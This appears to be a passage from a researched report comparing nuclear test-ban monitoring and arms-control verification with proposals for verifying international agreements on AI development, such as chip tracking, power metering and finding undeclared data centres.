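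Progress still depended on politics. Governments objected for years to sending each other continuous live recordings, and dropped their objections only as the Cold War ended. The CTBTO, which now runs the monitoring network, credits the group with keeping the idea of a full ban alive when governments lacked the will for one. The CTBTO has an interest in saying so, but the timetable supports its claim. Negotiators began work on the treaty in 1994 and finished in 1996, drawing heavily on the group's designs. The end of the Cold War best explains why a treaty became possible, and the group's preparation helps explain why negotiators finished so quickly.

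### The network and its treaty

On 10 September 1996, the UN General Assembly voted 158 to 3 to adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. President Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities, of which 321 are stations and 16 are laboratories. The stations include 170 that record seismic waves, 80 that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that detect low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and 11 that detect sound in the oceans. Inspectors had certified 303 of the facilities by late 2021. The 1958 network, which was never built, would have had almost the same number of seismic posts. Console thinks it could have monitored the world down to magnitude 3, where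 signals are ten times weaker than at the magnitude 4 its designers expected.

In February 2000 the data centre in Vienna took over from the one in Arlington. It collects and analyses the recordings and sends the results to the states that have signed the treaty. Those states decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test, so the staff never have to accuse a member.

North Korea, which has not signed the test ban treaty, carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected them all. Ringdal and colleagues, who helped design the system, think this confirms that it is adequate. The detections are good evidence that the network is sensitive, but weaker evidence that it would catch a country trying to hide a test, because North Korea announced its tests.

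Muffled tests remain the hardest to detect. Khalturin and colleagues estimate that a fully muffled explosion of about five kilotons would register magnitude 3 to 3.5, while the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 5 for an ordinary explosion of that size. These figures imply that muffling weakens the signal by a factor of some 30 to 90, which is serious but well below the factor of 300 that alarmed negotiators in 1959. Some scientists also feared that signals from mining would overwhelm monitoring stations. Detectable mining blasts are about a hundred times rarer than early forecasts predicted, because miners usually set off many charges in sequence, which weakens the signal.

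The treaty cannot come into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and until then no state can demand an on-site inspection. The US Senate rejected ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000, but President Putin withdrew that ratification in November 2023, saying he was matching the American position. Russia remains a signatory and kept its monitoring stations in the network. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty not tested by time") reports that 179 countries had ratified by September 2026 and that Russian officials blame the United States for the deadlock.

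The current American position on nuclear testing is unclear. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. In late October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) observed that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements from senior officials did not clarify whether the president meant explosions.

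*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump also accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that August that any new test could set off an arms race. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in October 2026 American scientists blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test, so they could get better at detecting the kind of secret testing that China is alleged to conduct. The dispute of 1959 therefore continues, now over China instead of the Soviet Union.

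The network has kept running through the invasion of Ukraine and Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of the test ban treaty. It has lasted partly because its data has other uses. American earthquake bulletins improved markedly once they included the data, and the network recorded the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Another reason is that governments that distrust each other can share recordings without having to agree on what the recordings prove. But the network cannot stop a government from testing. If the United States or Russia set off a nuclear bomb, the network would record the explosion, and governments would decide whether and how to respond.

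### Why an AI model gives off no such signal

Seismic waves cross borders, so one country can record another's nuclear tests without permission. In 1968 the United States and Norway agreed to build a large group of seismometers in south-eastern Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests.

Training an AI model also leaves physical traces, chiefly the electricity use and heat of a large data centre. These traces show heavy computing, but not whether the computers are training a model that can hack power grids or answering customers' questions. After training, the weights can sit on a disk without producing any signal. This is one reason proposals for verifying AI agreements often start with chips and data centres, which are easier to count.

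An explosion's yield is also a single physical quantity, and two constants relate it to the seismic signal. No single physical quantity underlies a model's dangerous abilities, which is partly why scores in the government institutes' joint tests depended so much on the testers' choices. Testers also need the developer's permission to test a closed model, so their position is closer to that of the scientists who measured a rival's bomb by invitation in 1988 than to that of the seismologists in Norway.

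Some of the seismologists' methods would still work. A standing group with a long mandate could keep practising on open models while relations were bad, as seismologists did on earthquakes. It would also have to avoid the error of the yield dispute, in which American analysts had a sound formula for Nevada but misjudged how far it applied to Kazakhstan. A danger threshold that one country worked out on its own models, in its own language and with its own testing software, could mislead in the same way, so both governments would need to check it on each other's models before either used it to accuse the other of breaking an agreement.

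## Research on why agreements between rivals last or fail

Rivals reached agreement in the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear security work, the naval agreement and the test bans, so these cases don't show how often rivals fail to agree. Most of the time, they do fail. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and two rivals that cut their forces in step could keep the same balance of power for less money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why rivals seldom make such cuts.

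### Enough inspection, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse to let a rival's inspectors go wherever they like because inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as how well a base is defended, that the rival could use in a war or an arms race. Agreements between rivals are usually thought to fail because each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because unrestricted inspections could end that fear.

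Two limits therefore have to be compatible:

*D* ≤ *S*

*D* is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and *S* is the highest chance of detection that the inspected government can safely allow. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a deal can fail even when both sides want it. Suppose Belmar promises Arden not to build a certain weapon.

1. A secret programme would cost Belmar 4 points, with one chance in five of succeeding within a year. Success would be worth 100 points, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 100 − 4 = 16.
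2. The deal is worth 25 points to Belmar. Belmar loses them if the programme succeeds, because Arden then sees the weapon, or if it fails and Arden detects it. If *p* is the chance of detection, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8*p*) × 25. This reaches 16 when *p* is 0.55, so *D* is 55 per cent.
3. Arden's satellites and spies would catch cheating only 30 per cent of the time, so Arden needs inspectors. Keeping the deal is worth 60 points to Arden, and attacking Belmar is worth 50. Every extra ten percentage points of detection reveals secrets that make an attack worth 5 points more. At 50 per cent detection, attacking is as attractive as keeping the deal, so *S* is 50 per cent.

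Since 55 is more than 50, there is no deal. If a better sensor cut the leak from 5 points to 2, *S* would rise to 80 per cent and the two governments could agree on anything between 55 and 80. If Arden's satellites could reach 55 per cent on their own, the deal would need no inspectors.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would see its work on stealth aircraft. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at one production site, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

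Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research into captured recordings, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect himself. Inspectors wanted to search his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

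Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them. They never limited armies or air forces. France wanted inspections, and Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how many failed negotiations their theory explains. Some successes also have more than one explanation. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the first Soviet-American limits on long-range missiles, agreed in 1972 after an attempt in 1964 had failed. But by 1972 Soviet missiles sat in silos while space rockets flew from well-known sites, which also made it easier for analysts to tell the two apart.

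The theory also assumes that both governments want a deal. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, lists advantage as an aim of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that President Nixon pursued several of these aims in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A government that expects to win a race may turn down a deal that is safe and easy to check.

### Technologies with civilian uses

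Some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Inspectors need less access if they can easily tell military uses from civilian ones. They also learn fewer unrelated secrets if the technology has only a few uses.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside to see what it is making. But nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of a country's armed forces and economy, so inspectors see little else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's trade secrets, but did not mention any wider military risk.

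Anti-satellite weapons are hard to limit by agreement for two reasons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1970s satellites served many branches of the armed forces and the economy. American and Soviet negotiators failed to ban such weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. Soviet delegates wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian vehicle. Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology have the same two problems. Of these, only biotechnology is covered by a treaty, which has no inspectors.

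AI probably belongs in this group. A model that finds flaws in software can help someone repair the software or attack it, and companies and armies are adopting AI for almost everything. This makes it hard to agree on limits to what a country may build. Rules on conduct are easier to agree on because other governments can see some breaches for themselves, as naval crews could see a gun pointing at them, but they see a breach only after it has happened.

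### A broken pledge and three lapsed treaties

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama of the United States and Xi Jinping of China promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying.

In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before China and the United States agreed not to steal business secrets by hacking. FireEye also pointed to reforms in the Chinese armed forces and American criminal charges against Chinese officers. It could count only the break-ins it detected, so part of the fall may reflect hackers getting better at hiding. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was violating the agreement. A month later the US Justice Department charged two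 men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with years of hacking that included the theft of business secrets.

The pledge probably contributed to a lull, but it gave neither side a way to check compliance. As with the Biological Weapons Convention, whether an act broke the pledge also depended on its motive. An investigator who finds that someone has copied a company's files often cannot tell whether they were meant for an intelligence officer or a competitor.

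Treaties with strong verification have ended too. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, and inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in August 2019 the United States withdrew. American officials also objected that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit.

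The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. The United States left in November 2020, after complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Russia left in December 2021.

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that the Biden administration extended it for five years in 2021 without conditions. Some experts had wanted a shorter extension, to push Russia into talks on weapons the treaty didn't cover. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

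Scholars have studied whether a treaty's exit clauses, legal force and enforcement affect how well it works. INF and Open Skies had no end date but let members withdraw with six months' notice, while New START had a fixed term and allowed one extension. All three treaties, now lapsed, broke down as relations between Washington and Moscow worsened, which gives little support to the idea that drafting alone can save an agreement.

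NIPP (2026), from an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the process. The United States fit this description when it stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after accusing Russia of violating it. By contrast, Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, credits verified treaties with arguably preventing a worse nuclear arms race. The INF record supports both views, since the two countries permanently destroyed missiles under the treaty but its ban on new ones eventually failed.

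### Safety work that rivals could share

Governments can work together on AI safety without a treaty, but the work may help a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

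Bucknall and colleagues look for AI topics with the same quality by asking whether joint work would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm.

| Area | Why it may be safe | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | They mostly confirm facts that both sides already claim | A hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance |
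| Shared protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident | They write down what both sides already know | Governments bending the standard to suit their own companies |
| Shared computers and software | Each side can see how the other uses them | The same equipment can train harmful models |
| Evaluations | They measure models without improving them directly | Techniques that draw out a model's full ability can help a rival |

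The 22 researchers judge verification research and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. To guard against hidden flaws, they suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find weaknesses. These are informed opinions from a group with no members at Chinese institutions, and Chinese officials might rank the dangers differently.

Governments have partly started with the harder forms of cooperation. The AI institutes run joint evaluations, though mostly among allies, and Scott Bessent wants to compare testing methods with China. The promised US-China channel lacks a definition of an AI incident, and agreeing on one would be less risky and more immediately useful.

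### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

A government that wanted to verify limits on AI development would have to check that a company used its declared computers as it claimed and that nobody was using undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts and, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to make these checks for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

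For example, suppose a company declares that its data centre spent 60 days training a model. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the training at random, repeat them on computers that both governments trust and compare the results. Power meters show that the chips ran at full load for 90 days. The company then has to explain the other 30 days, which it may have spent training a second, secret model.

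*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds ways to find undeclared computers. (A GPU is the type of chip most used for AI.) The table combines its findings with those of Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip did | Sabotage by a chip's supplier, and activity on chips without the features | Some features are common, but serious technical problems remain |
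| Devices that read traffic between chips | Differences between declared and actual work | Data centres without the devices | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters and repeated calculations | Computing time that nobody has explained | Fake work designed to pass the check | Needs trusted computers and better tests for fakes |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small or disguised ones, and what any of them compute | Usable now without permission |
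| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Chips that people already own | Feasible with the help of a few manufacturers |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, and sometimes their purpose | Projects with a small, loyal staff | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Possible evidence of any violation | Unknown, because agencies keep their abilities secret | In use, but hard for third parties to confirm |

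Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until engineers make substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of the problem by proposing a way to collect raw evidence of how a group of computers is used, for others to check later. It does not cover undeclared computers.

Undeclared computers are the hardest part of the problem, and how hard they are to find depends on how many chips a site holds. A data centre with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws some 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips has the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites of 10,000 chips if nobody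 hides them, but that hidden sites of up to 100,000 might escape notice. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on one open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Ownership records narrow the search, since Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. New chips are easier to track because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the specialised memory, and Taiwan's TSMC does most of the manufacturing.

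Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic than Baker and colleagues. They think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, given strong political will and some help from the country under inspection. The two assessments are compatible if governments accept crude methods. An inspector who sees that a data centre has no power can be fairly sure it isn't training anything, but the shutdown would also stop the company from serving customers. Subtler methods would let permitted work continue, but engineers have not finished developing them.

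### How long a pause could hold

Even a verified agreement may weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of two countries that stop improving their best AI systems but keep installing chips. Because each country has more chips every month, a secret restart would progress faster in the second year than in the first. The other country would have less time to respond, so deterring a restart would take more monitoring. The agreement fails once the cost of that monitoring exceeds one country's gains from cooperating.

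In Gan's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. After two years of the pause, it needs less than six months. Cooperation stops making sense after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, that would happen after 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would have no reason to begin cooperating. Safety research that each side could verify would extend the 18.9-month limit to 25.5 months.

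Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed others, so these figures illustrate the argument and are not predictions. None of these variations could sustain the five-year pause in that scenario. Gan also counts only the resources spent on monitoring. Including the secrets that inspectors would learn would probably shorten the pause further. Limits on new chips would help a pause last longer, and some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include caps on chip production.

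### Too diffuse and too valuable

Many sceptics would say that none of this matters, because AI is too widespread to monitor and too valuable for any government to limit. NIPP's general objection to arms control is that hostile governments will not give up capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and both Washington and Beijing describe AI that way. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before the September summit, also says that readers should not count the two leaders out.

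The sceptics' best evidence concerns research on algorithms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Better techniques also reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, so the data centres that inspectors must find get smaller each year.

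Scher replies that developers cannot rely on small experiments alone, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model. They have to test ideas at a larger scale, which is easier to detect. He estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for interviews and whistleblower rewards to be useful. He lists 28 ways to check limits on research, from automatic reviews of a company's code to auditors who work permanently inside it. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligent AI, and he accepts that some of the methods may prove undesirable. His argument would also be weaker if AI systems took over most of the research, because people can copy software and can hide it more easily than a team of scientists.

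Coe and Vaynman show that a deal can work however tempting it is to cheat, provided that inspectors can detect cheating and learn nothing else of military use. The claim that AI is too valuable to bargain over is therefore weaker on its own. The more valuable AI is, the more likely detection must be to deter cheating, and as AI spreads, detection becomes less likely. For a general halt to AI research, the chance of detection today looks far below what deterrence would require.

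Agreements that ask less look easier to sustain. A promise to report AI incidents or to run an agreed biological test before releasing a model would give up little advantage, so neither government would gain much by cheating. Neither promise would require a search for hidden chips, unless the test also had to cover secret models. More ambitious limits would need years of preparation. Scher and Thiergart advise starting early on tracking the chip supply, building data centres that both rivals can trust and protecting model weights from theft.
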